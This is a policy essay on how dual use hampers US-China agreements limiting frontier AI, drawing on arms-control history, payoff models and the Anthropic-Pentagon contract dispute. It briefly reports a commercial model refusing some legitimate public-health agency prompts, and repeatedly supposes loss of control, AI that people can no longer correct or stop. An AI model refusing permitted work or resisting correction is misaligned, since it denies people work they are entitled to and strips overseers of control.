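# Dual use as an obstacle to drawing a line around frontier AI risk

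## What the line is meant to separate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Governments want these systems for wealth and military strength, but some of the people who build them believe they could cause a catastrophe no country would escape. An international agreement that guarded against the catastrophe without limiting the competition would need a line between the systems it restricts and those it permits. That line is hard to draw because AI is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and the model a state wants for its economy may be the same one its rivals fear. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk regularly about the risks and benefits of AI, but they have not yet settled which AI they mean.

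### The September 2026 agreement

On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council published its own text a day later. As quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two texts match almost clause for clause, except that the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

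Neither government's wording separates frontier AI from ordinary systems. A US executive order of the same month renamed AI "Super Intelligence", so the American term covers spam filters as well as the strongest model in a company's laboratory. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries would adopt the term. In older writing on AI, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that far outperforms people at almost everything. A dialogue limited to that meaning would leave out nearly all the AI now in use.

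The word "incident" is just as vague. The White House gave no criterion for one, as Stan notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), although American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry statement that ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes as one page long and light on details. An accident with a military AI system could plausibly fall under either arrangement.

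Both texts promised a "next" exchange because Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already held the first in September, during trade talks in New York, according to China's Commerce Ministry in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Bessent expected the two sides to use the November exchange to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary whose author had spoken to people close to the Chinese negotiators, proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control. Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.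 The commentary argues that without shared definitions, the two sides have nothing to coordinate.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

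It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month. Xinhua reported none in its account of the leaders' meeting, and five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next dialogue was set for November. The commentary suggested that the agenda cover what developers must do before they release a system.

The United States and China kept competing during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said on his return that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already limited the scope of the talks in September, when he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An agreement between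 the two governments will have to leave out much of AI.

### Shared risk, relative gain and two kinds of dual use

Zhang (2026), in *中美AI合作有何新空间*, argues that cooperation between China and the United States depends on separating technological competition, national security and global risk. Zhang proposes a set of red lines and a list of areas for cooperation. Each country would keep tight restrictions on military AI, the ability to attack critical infrastructure and advanced chip design. The two would work together on AI safety, basic science, technical standards and energy-efficient computing.

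That is a sensible way to sort research projects. A joint project on weather forecasting can exclude military work by contract, and reviewers can check the project against its terms. General-purpose models are hard to sort this way because they are trained on broad data and can do many unrelated tasks, both civilian and military. Nobody has to decide during training which of those tasks a model will do, and a ministry of health and a ministry of defence can run identical copies. A model's makers can state its training compute fairly precisely, but they can say much less about everything it will turn out to be good for. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

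Two further terms describe what states stand to lose and gain. A shared risk is a danger that would harm rival states alike, whoever caused it, and the usual example is loss of control. The analysts interviewed in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) added terrorist attacks that AI makes easier, which could endanger both the United States and China. A relative gain is an advantage that counts because a rival lacks it. For example, a better missile defence is worth most to a state when no other state has one. Many benefits of AI are not relative gains, since a drug discovered with AI in Shanghai works just as well on patients in Ohio.

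"Dual use" has two senses, and confusing them causes problems. In arms control and export control, it means having both civilian and military uses. In biology, and in much writing on AI safety, it often means having both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, the same study of a virus may help a vaccine maker and a terrorist. The two distinctions are independent. Scheduling aircraft maintenance for an air force is a military use of a model that threatens nobody with catastrophe, while a criminal who uses the same model to break into a hospital's network is making harmful civilian use of it. Below, "dual use" without a qualifier means having both civilian and military uses.

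The distinction matters for the agreement because the shared danger extends beyond military AI. A commercial laboratory with no military customers could train a system and lose control of it. The principle Bessent described, a human in every major military decision, would not prevent that accident even if both armies followed it faithfully.

### Why both states build

A small example shows what a line has to do. Two states each decide whether to build a powerful AI system. If only one builds, it gains an advantage A and its rival loses A. Each builder also imposes an expected loss D on both states, where D is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage. If both build, the advantages cancel and the expected losses add up. One state's results are as follows, and the rival's are the mirror image.

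| | The rival refrains | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **The state refrains** | 0 | −A − D |
| **The state builds** | A − D | −2D |

Take A = 10 and D = 4, in any unit. If the rival refrains, building brings 6 and refraining brings 0. If the rival builds, building brings −8 and refraining brings −14. Building comes out ahead by A − D = 6 in both columns, so it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Since the rival reasons in the same way, both build and both end at −8, although they could have had 0 if neither had built. This is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. (Adding the dangers overstates the loss a little when each risk is large, since a catastrophe of this kind happens only once. The conclusion stands.)

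AI company executives have described the upper right cell in their own terms. ABC News reported that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create "significant national security risk". A laboratory or country that slows down alone falls behind and still bears the danger its rival creates. Zhang describes the same trap between governments, in which one side invests more because it fears the other will gain a decisive advantage, and the other responds in kind.

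This reasoning holds only if A is larger than D. If D were larger, refraining would be the dominant strategy and each state would stop without a treaty. This makes the dispute over how dangerous AI is important, and nobody can settle it by measurement. ABC News cites a safety researcher at Anthropic who put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%, while the analysts it interviewed disagreed about the likelihood of a catastrophe. A government that accepted the 10% figure would find few advantages large enough to outweigh the risk, but neither Washington nor Beijing acts as though it accepts that figure.

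The example also leaves out the benefits that do not depend on being ahead. Suppose building brings each builder a further benefit B, from things such as medicines and cheaper software. When both build, each now gets B − 2D. With B = 9 that comes to 1, slightly better than the 0 from a complete ban, so two sensible governments would reject the ban. Yet both would prefer an arrangement that kept the benefit of 9 and removed the danger.

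### What a line would have to do

A line offers that arrangement if it bars what produces D and leaves what produces A and B. If the danger and the advantage came from different machines, states could ban the dangerous one and go on competing with the other. They would have little reason to cheat, since the banned machine would bring its owner a share of the danger and no advantage. Dual use creates the difficulty when a single system produces both. Barring the danger then also bars the advantage, and a state that secretly breaks the agreement still gains A − D. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, made a similar point to ABC News about the September summit. She said both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

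Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a line bars activities that produce a share *a* of the advantage A and a share *d* of the danger D. A state that crosses it alone gains *a*A and suffers *d*D. With the numbers above, if the line catches 80% of the danger and only 20% of the advantage, the state gains 2 and loses 3.2, so it does better to comply. If the line catches half of each, the state gains 5 and loses 2. An indiscriminate line therefore leaves states tempted to break it, even though both would be safer if it held. The agreement needs something more, such as a rival who can see the breach and respond while the response still matters.

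Five tests for any proposed line follow from this.

1. It tracks the danger. The systems that it bars should be the ones that produce D, and few dangerous systems should fall on the permitted side. A proxy such as size or cost is useful only so far as it goes along with the danger.

2. It spares what states will not give up. The smaller the share of A and B that it takes away, the less anyone has to gain by refusing to sign or by cheating. How much a state would lose depends partly on integration, meaning how deeply AI is already embedded in its armed forces and economy.

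3. Others can observe a breach in time. This depends on distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell forbidden work from permitted work. "In time" means before the state that crosses the line has secured its advantage or caused the accident. Evidence that arrives a year after a training run may be accurate and of no use.

4. It is hard to get round. If a developer can reach the forbidden capability by a route that stays formally on the permitted side, compliance with the rule tells a rival very little.

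5. It lasts. Computing gets cheaper, methods improve and rivals copy one another, so a line that fits this year's systems may bar harmless ones in a few years, or miss dangerous ones that have become easy to build.

These tests conflict with one another. If negotiators set a line low enough to catch every dangerous system, it will probably also catch commercial work that no government would agree to stop. If they raise it to spare that work, it will miss some dangerous systems. A rule about how an army uses its models may cost the civilian economy almost nothing, but a foreign inspector would have to see inside a command post to check it.

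## How dual use makes agreements harder

Anyone who checks whether a state is keeping a rule will usually see things the rule doesn't cover. An inspector who visits a base to count forbidden missiles also sees the fences, the radar and the permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this side effect is the main reason states arm without agreed limits, at a cost of about $2.7 trillion worldwide in 2016. In their view, states can always prove compliance by letting in enough inspectors but refuse because of what else the inspectors would learn, so fear of cheating doesn't explain the lack of limits.

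### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. An agreement between them must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it. The security requirement is that monitoring doesn't reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

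If we leave out the discount on future payoffs, the transparency requirement is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the agreement saves the two states compared with having none, and therefore the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheating state gains from the new weapon, and k is the cost of the attempt. The cheating state loses the reward if the other state catches it trying, and also if it succeeds, because everyone then knows about the weapon.

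Take S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1. If λ is 0.2, an attempt is worth 5 to the cheat, and monitoring has to catch at least 37.5% of unfinished attempts to deter it. If the weapon is quicker to build and λ is 0.3, the attempt is worth 8 and monitoring has to catch about 71%. Now suppose that inspections thorough enough to catch more than half would reveal so much that the watching state would do better to exploit it. An agreement on the slower weapon is possible, with a detection rate between 37.5% and 50%. An agreement on the faster one isn't. (In the full model the other quantities move too, but the example holds them still.)

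Dual use makes violations of an agreement harder to detect. When a weapon resembles a civilian technology, a state that is cheating can claim its work is civilian, so the state monitoring it needs more access to detect violations at the same rate.

In the model, some agreement would also always be possible if inspections revealed compliance and nothing else, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would be no better off than with no agreement, while compliance would save both sides the cost of arming. This matters for AI because people often assume that the size of the prize rules out a deal. But the result depends on the two states being able to bargain over what they save. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is less hopeful about a race that might end in a lasting monopoly, because the leader would have little reason to join even a modest scheme in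 which each side warns the other of large training runs.

Coe and Vaynman test their account on three rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. In Iraq after 1991, inspectors looking for weapons programmes needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the war of 2003 followed.

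Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which take years to build and which spies could count in the shipyards. They never agreed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspections could have solved this problem, as the Allies had shown in Germany after 1919, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stockpiles were. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers could also have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would have had to tell a military lorry from a commercial one, but every economy would have had to do without lorries. Negotiators face the same choice with AI, where a limit that covers both military and civilian uses is easier to verify but sacrifices more civilian uses.

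In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The negotiators settled for much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases because they differ widely, so the cases show the trade-off between verification and secrecy in different settings, but not how often it decides the outcome.

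### Which technologies suffer most

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why dual use has ruined some negotiations and barely affected others. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone can't explain the difference. They propose two variables to explain it, distinguishability and integration.

How easily states can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones depends on what the two versions look like, whether they come from different production lines, where and how states deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. When the uses are hard to tell apart, states need more monitoring to detect cheating.

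Integration across the military and the civilian economy is highest for cheap technologies with many uses. When it is high, the same inspection reveals more sensitive information. An inspector who visits a commercial drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones may learn the weak points of other military drones, how many the country could build in a war, and the company's trade secrets.

The two variables give four combinations.

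| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles. Intercontinental missiles since 1970; space technology from 1957 to 1970. | Inspections expose a lot, but states can manage with few of them. Warships, aircraft, artillery, armoured vehicles. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need close inspections and can often accept them. Nuclear and chemical technology; long-range rockets before 1970. | States need close inspections and cannot accept them. Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970. |

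Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". To test the theory, they listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They found 24 and divided them into 29 episodes because some changed over time. They rated each episode on both variables, then used treaty texts, negotiating records and declassified intelligence to see which obstacles negotiators had faced.

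For the five technologies in the dead zone, states reached only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Of the six technologies that had few uses but whose military and civilian versions were hard to tell apart, agreements covered nuclear technology, chemical technology and early biotechnology. The other sixteen episodes in which inspections were the main worry fell in the top right cell, and states agreed to limits in many of them. They relied on their own intelligence services or restricted inspectors to certain places, such as ports of entry.

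The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose dual-use character changed over time. In 1964 the superpowers tried to freeze their missile forces. Soviet satellites and warheads used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres, so the two were easier to tell apart. The Americans dropped their demand, and the two sides agreed on limits.

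Military and civilian space technology became harder to tell apart over time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections, because a weapon in orbit would have been hard to disguise. Then spacecraft became more versatile, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, the Soviets repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon.

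Coe and Vaynman instead credit the missile agreements to better spy satellites, although the two papers share an author. The intelligence record favours the later paper's explanation, because by 1962 the Americans had found the main Soviet launch facilities but could not tell what they were for. Still, both explanations suggest how states can deal with an ambiguous technology. They can improve their surveillance, or they can build and deploy the technology in a way that makes its purpose obvious.

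These findings are limited because the ratings are the researchers' own judgements and the top left cell holds only two episodes, both from the space age. Vaynman and Volpe also say that technology is one of several influences. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty created by a change of leadership or social unrest can also make adversaries more willing to sign agreements.

### "Safe" and "dangerous" atomic work

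In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American undersecretary of state, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It was an early attempt to draw a line between dangerous and safe activities in a dual-use field. It argued that inspection alone could never police rival nations, so it proposed giving the dangerous activities to an international authority and leaving the safe ones to countries and companies.

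An activity was classed as safe if it could not physically contribute to a bomb, even if its operators wanted it to and had very little supervision. It was classed as dangerous if it helped someone obtain the raw materials, produce plutonium or uranium-235, or turn either into a weapon. The dangerous activities included enrichment, running reactors that make plutonium, and even uranium mining, which is many steps away from having a bomb. Small research reactors and radioactive tracers for medicine were classed as safe.

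Power stations were the difficult case. The Acheson-Lilienthal report accepted some of them as safe if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which contains an additive that spoils it for explosives. Removing the additive would take a large plant and considerable skill. The report estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one such reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

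The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, because only a dangerous plant could make the fuel for a safe reactor. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one from a dangerous reactor. The protection denaturing offered also depended on the chemistry and engineering of 1946, which the report predicted would change. It warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed" and that nobody should trust an agency unable to redraw it. Later that year, a supplementary statement to the report tried to clear up public misunderstanding of how much safety denaturing offered.

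The plan failed for political reasons before technology could make it unworkable. The United States took a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union vetoed it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 drew the line elsewhere. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, but they could still enrich uranium, which the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 had proposed taking out of national hands altogether. In return, they accepted international inspections.

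Vaynman and Volpe explain that governments could accept nuclear inspectors because a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military danger. Peaceful and military nuclear work were hard to tell apart, but nuclear work was isolated enough for outsiders to inspect it closely.

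### Where general-purpose AI falls

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with technologies covered by earlier arms control, rates AI's military and civilian uses as inseparable. It rates those of nuclear technology as easier to separate, partly because outsiders can observe some enrichment.

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) argues that civilian and military uses of a general-purpose model are hard to tell apart through most of its development. Both use the same data, algorithms and computing power, though Hickey thinks computing power offers the best chance of distinguishing them. Training makes the distinction harder, because the more general a model is, the less its abilities reveal about its owner's plans. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could also help medics sort casualties on a battlefield. After training, a company can adapt a model to plan deliveries,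 and an army can adapt the same model to plan its supplies. Differences are most likely to appear at the end, when an army has to connect the model to its own equipment and test it, which takes time and may leave traces.

At least three of Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes make agreements on AI harder. The military and civilian copies of a model can be identical, they come from the same training run, and conversion between the two uses can be very fast.

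AI is also spreading through armies and economies, which makes inspections riskier for the country being inspected. Daley gives the example of a large cluster of AI chips, an industrial installation that outsiders can find but that may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. A monitor checking whether a training run had stayed under an agreed size might also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work. Daley wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other information, but considers it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

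Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI belongs in the dead zone and that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". This forecast is a reasonable extrapolation from drones and cyber weapons, but it is stronger than their evidence allows. Their list leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and stealth, and much military AI is of this kind. Including such technologies would have added more failures, but Vaynman and Volpe recognise that states often had little reason to limit them.

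They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, since the effects of an action are easier to observe than the possession of a technology. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a port, but it works poorly for loss of control, because there may be nobody able to respond.

A more basic reason not to apply the theory directly is that it depends on whether an observer can tell military work from civilian work, and an agreement on a shared risk may not need that distinction. If a certain kind of system is dangerous whoever builds it, the agreement can ban it for armies and companies alike, much as the 1946 report judged a plant by what it could physically do. The inspector then has to tell forbidden AI from permitted AI, which might be easier.

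### A superintelligence project as an exception

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give, but argues that a project to build superintelligence, in the word's older sense, is different. Such a project would need the very largest data centres, so outsiders could distinguish it from most civilian AI work. No economy depends on superintelligence, since nobody has it yet. A state could also protect its secrets by keeping the project's computers away from those that run its military AI. If these arguments are right, the project belongs in the top left cell with the intercontinental missiles.

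They also think the agreement could survive with imperfect monitoring. In the earlier example with A = 10 and D = 4, a state that built alone gained 6, so it would build regardless of what its rival did. Katzke and Futerman add further drawbacks to building, above all the chance that a nuclear-armed rival attacks before the builder can finish. If these lower a lone builder's payoff by another 7, building alone brings −1, and the state would rather refrain as long as its rival does. If the rival builds, the state still does better to build too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each side wants restraint but needs to believe that the other will keep to it.

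In one illustration, two states each get 10 if both refrain from building and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival refrains, refraining is worth 10*p* and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so refraining is better if *p* is above one in nine. Quite crude monitoring could give a state that much confidence in its rival.

This result depends heavily on setting the payoff for being left behind at 0. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. A government that believed this would regard being left behind as close to the worst possible outcome. If we change the payoff to −50, the game is still a trust dilemma, but the state needs to be about 86% sure that its rival will cooperate, which requires good monitoring.

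The project would probably not be separate from the rest of AI, and that is a serious problem for the argument. The wartime Manhattan Project sent no intermediate products into the economy while it was running. AI development so far has constantly produced them, and a project aimed at superintelligence would probably yield a series of lesser models that companies and armies wanted to use. Inspectors would then be visiting a site that also produced the next commercial model and the next tool for intelligence analysts. The economy could depend on that project, even though it can't depend on a system that nobody has built.

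The intermediate products also make the line harder to draw, because a very large training run might be the next product, a step towards superintelligence, or both. Katzke and Futerman recommend aiming the treaty at projects that develop frontier general-purpose systems, which adds to the difficulty because those are the systems states most want to use.

A government could avoid this by keeping everything in-house, but it would give up the income and the military benefits, and word of a failed experiment might still save outsiders some effort. A better reply follows from Katzke and Futerman's assumption that superintelligence would arrive in a sudden leap, since gradual gains would spread between countries and leave nobody with a decisive lead. A ban on the leap alone would cost the economy little. But negotiators don't know where the leap begins, and a limit set safely below that point will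 prohibit some systems that already have customers.

So the project is closer to warships and aircraft than to intercontinental missiles, as long as the largest training runs remain easy to spot. Warships and aircraft had many uses, but states still managed to limit them with their own intelligence and a few restricted inspections. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread a run across many sites or achieve the same result with much less computing. The project would then move closer to the dead zone.

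### When the country is hard to read

The same technology can look harmless in one country and threatening in another. The United States has worried less about Taiwan's long dominance in advanced chips than about China's recent progress in technology. In the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) concludes that how easily others can distinguish civilian from military technology depends partly on the country that has it. Two factors are the state's control over private firms and civil-military integration, meaning how far the defence and civilian industries share technology, factories and staff. When both are high, a foreign government can't be confident that a civilian company's technology will stay civilian.

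Kot traces this problem through American export controls on China. For years after 1989, the United States tried to sell to civilian buyers and refuse military ones. In 1996, it let Chinese civilian users buy computers rated up to 7,000 on the performance scale of the time without a licence, while the limit for military users was 2,000. The policy made sense as long as officials believed they could tell the two groups apart, and China's market reforms encouraged that belief.

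Under Xi Jinping, China adopted a strategy of "military-civil fusion" to draw civilian technology into its armed forces. The United States first responded by restricting exports to individual companies. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese entities on the main US export blacklist for supporting military use rose from 132 to 712. In October 2022, the United States also restricted exports of advanced chips to every buyer in China.

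The sequence fits Kot's explanation, but it is only one case, and rising hostility between the United States and China could have produced much the same result. The wider relationship mattered a great deal in the 1980s, when the United States was helping to modernise China's armed forces against the Soviet Union and had little reason to care which buyers were civilian. Kot studied trade restrictions that one government imposed by itself, so applying the explanation to negotiated agreements is an inference.

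Dual use could make a treaty harder to verify if the treaty allowed companies to train models that it forbade to armies. An American inspector in China would have to judge whether a company was independent of the military, as well as inspect its computers. The US government has struggled to judge that even with its own intelligence. Its defence department removed the phone maker Xiaomi from a list of Chinese military companies after Xiaomi sued. Chinese inspectors would have similar trouble in the United States, where, according to scholarship that Kot cites, public and private institutions are even more closely entwined in defence innovation than they are in China. If a treaty bound companies and armies alike, inspectors would not have to determine who a model was for, but they would still have to decide whether to believe a company's records when its government had an interest in what those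 records showed.

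## Drawing the line between military and civilian use

The simplest line restricts how people use AI models rather than the models themselves. Governments agree to ban certain applications, or to have a person make certain decisions, but can still train, buy and sell any model. Negotiators then don't have to agree on how powerful a model may be. This works for a few decisions that no government wants to give to a machine. It does much less to prevent loss of control, because the same models now have civilian and military uses, and a model that nobody can control is dangerous in both.

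### Nuclear decisions and autonomous weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before.

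The two presidents' promise not to leave the launch decision to a machine draws a good line because it covers so little. It concerns a decision, so it applies to models of any size and won't go out of date as they improve. Presumably neither president wanted to leave the decision to a machine, so neither gave up an advantage by making the promise, and neither would gain one by breaking it. That matters because no foreign inspector could check who, or what, decides in the minutes before a launch.

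But a president decides based on warnings, intelligence and advice, and AI could shape all of these even if a human still gives the order. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) extends the principle to the surrounding systems. According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

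The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against the resolution. Many experts, including former military officials, had warned that AI could pass false or corrupted data to decision-makers and lead to a hasty launch. The change of president may explain the American vote as much as the resolution's wider scope does. In the same session, the United States and Russia were among only five states to oppose a separate resolution on military AI, under which governments would hold informal exchanges in Geneva.

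Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for much longer. UN guidance defines these as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Banning or restricting them would also draw the line by use, since an army could still use the same AI for navigation or maintenance.

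On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on AI weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiations or were open to them, but the convention makes decisions by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia also refused to accept the word "negotiate". A group of experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

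The two cases differ in what a state would have to give up. An army that expects to fight with large numbers of cheap drones may see an advantage in letting them choose targets, especially when an enemy jams their radio links. States can easily agree on a line drawn by use when none of them wants the forbidden use, but the great powers' reluctance in Geneva suggests that at least some of them want weapons that choose their own targets.

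Dual use also makes autonomous weapons hard to define. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the example of an insurgent who disables a self-driving car's crash-avoidance system and uses the car to ram the gates of a military base. If the purpose of a deployment decides what counts as an autonomous weapon, the car becomes one for the length of the attack. The paper instead calls it a car *used as* an autonomous weapon, so that the term's meaning doesn't change with every momentary use.

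A general-purpose model would change uses all the time. One copy might choose targets in the morning and check supply contracts in the afternoon, with no change to the model. Inspectors could count missiles because they could identify a missile even when nobody was firing it. To enforce a rule about a model's use, they would have to know what the model was doing at any given time.

### Commercial models in military service

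On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to CDAO (2025), the companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps with little direction. The planned uses ranged from warfighting and intelligence to business systems. The office called this a "commercial-first approach". It was also giving general-purpose models to the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, and offering AI through existing military platforms such as the Maven Smart System.

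The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the U.S. government's use of models from Anthropic, one of the four companies. Defence and intelligence agencies have used its model Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Five months later, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to civilian executive agencies, Congress and the courts. In spring 2026 the National Security Agency and NASA both began using a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, according to news reports that the court cites.

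The strictness of a model's safeguards is a poor guide to whether its user is military. Claude Gov has fewer safeguards than the commercial version, but a civilian health agency that studies dangerous diseases may also need answers that a company would withhold from the public. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission.

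Armed forces can also use models without a contract. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama into a tool for military intelligence called ChatBIT. The work appeared in a research paper, which doesn't establish that any unit used the tool in operations. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to stop someone who already had a copy. Days after the report, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies use Llama.

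Other published evidence from China concerns specialised systems. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Its military purpose is obvious because few civilians need to locate the radar on a warship. ChatBIT, by contrast, began as a model that could equally have been used for civilian work such as answering customer complaints.

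### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to draw a line based on use in its contracts. Its terms for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these restrictions for a time and gave the company a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force.

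In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

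Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He warned that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

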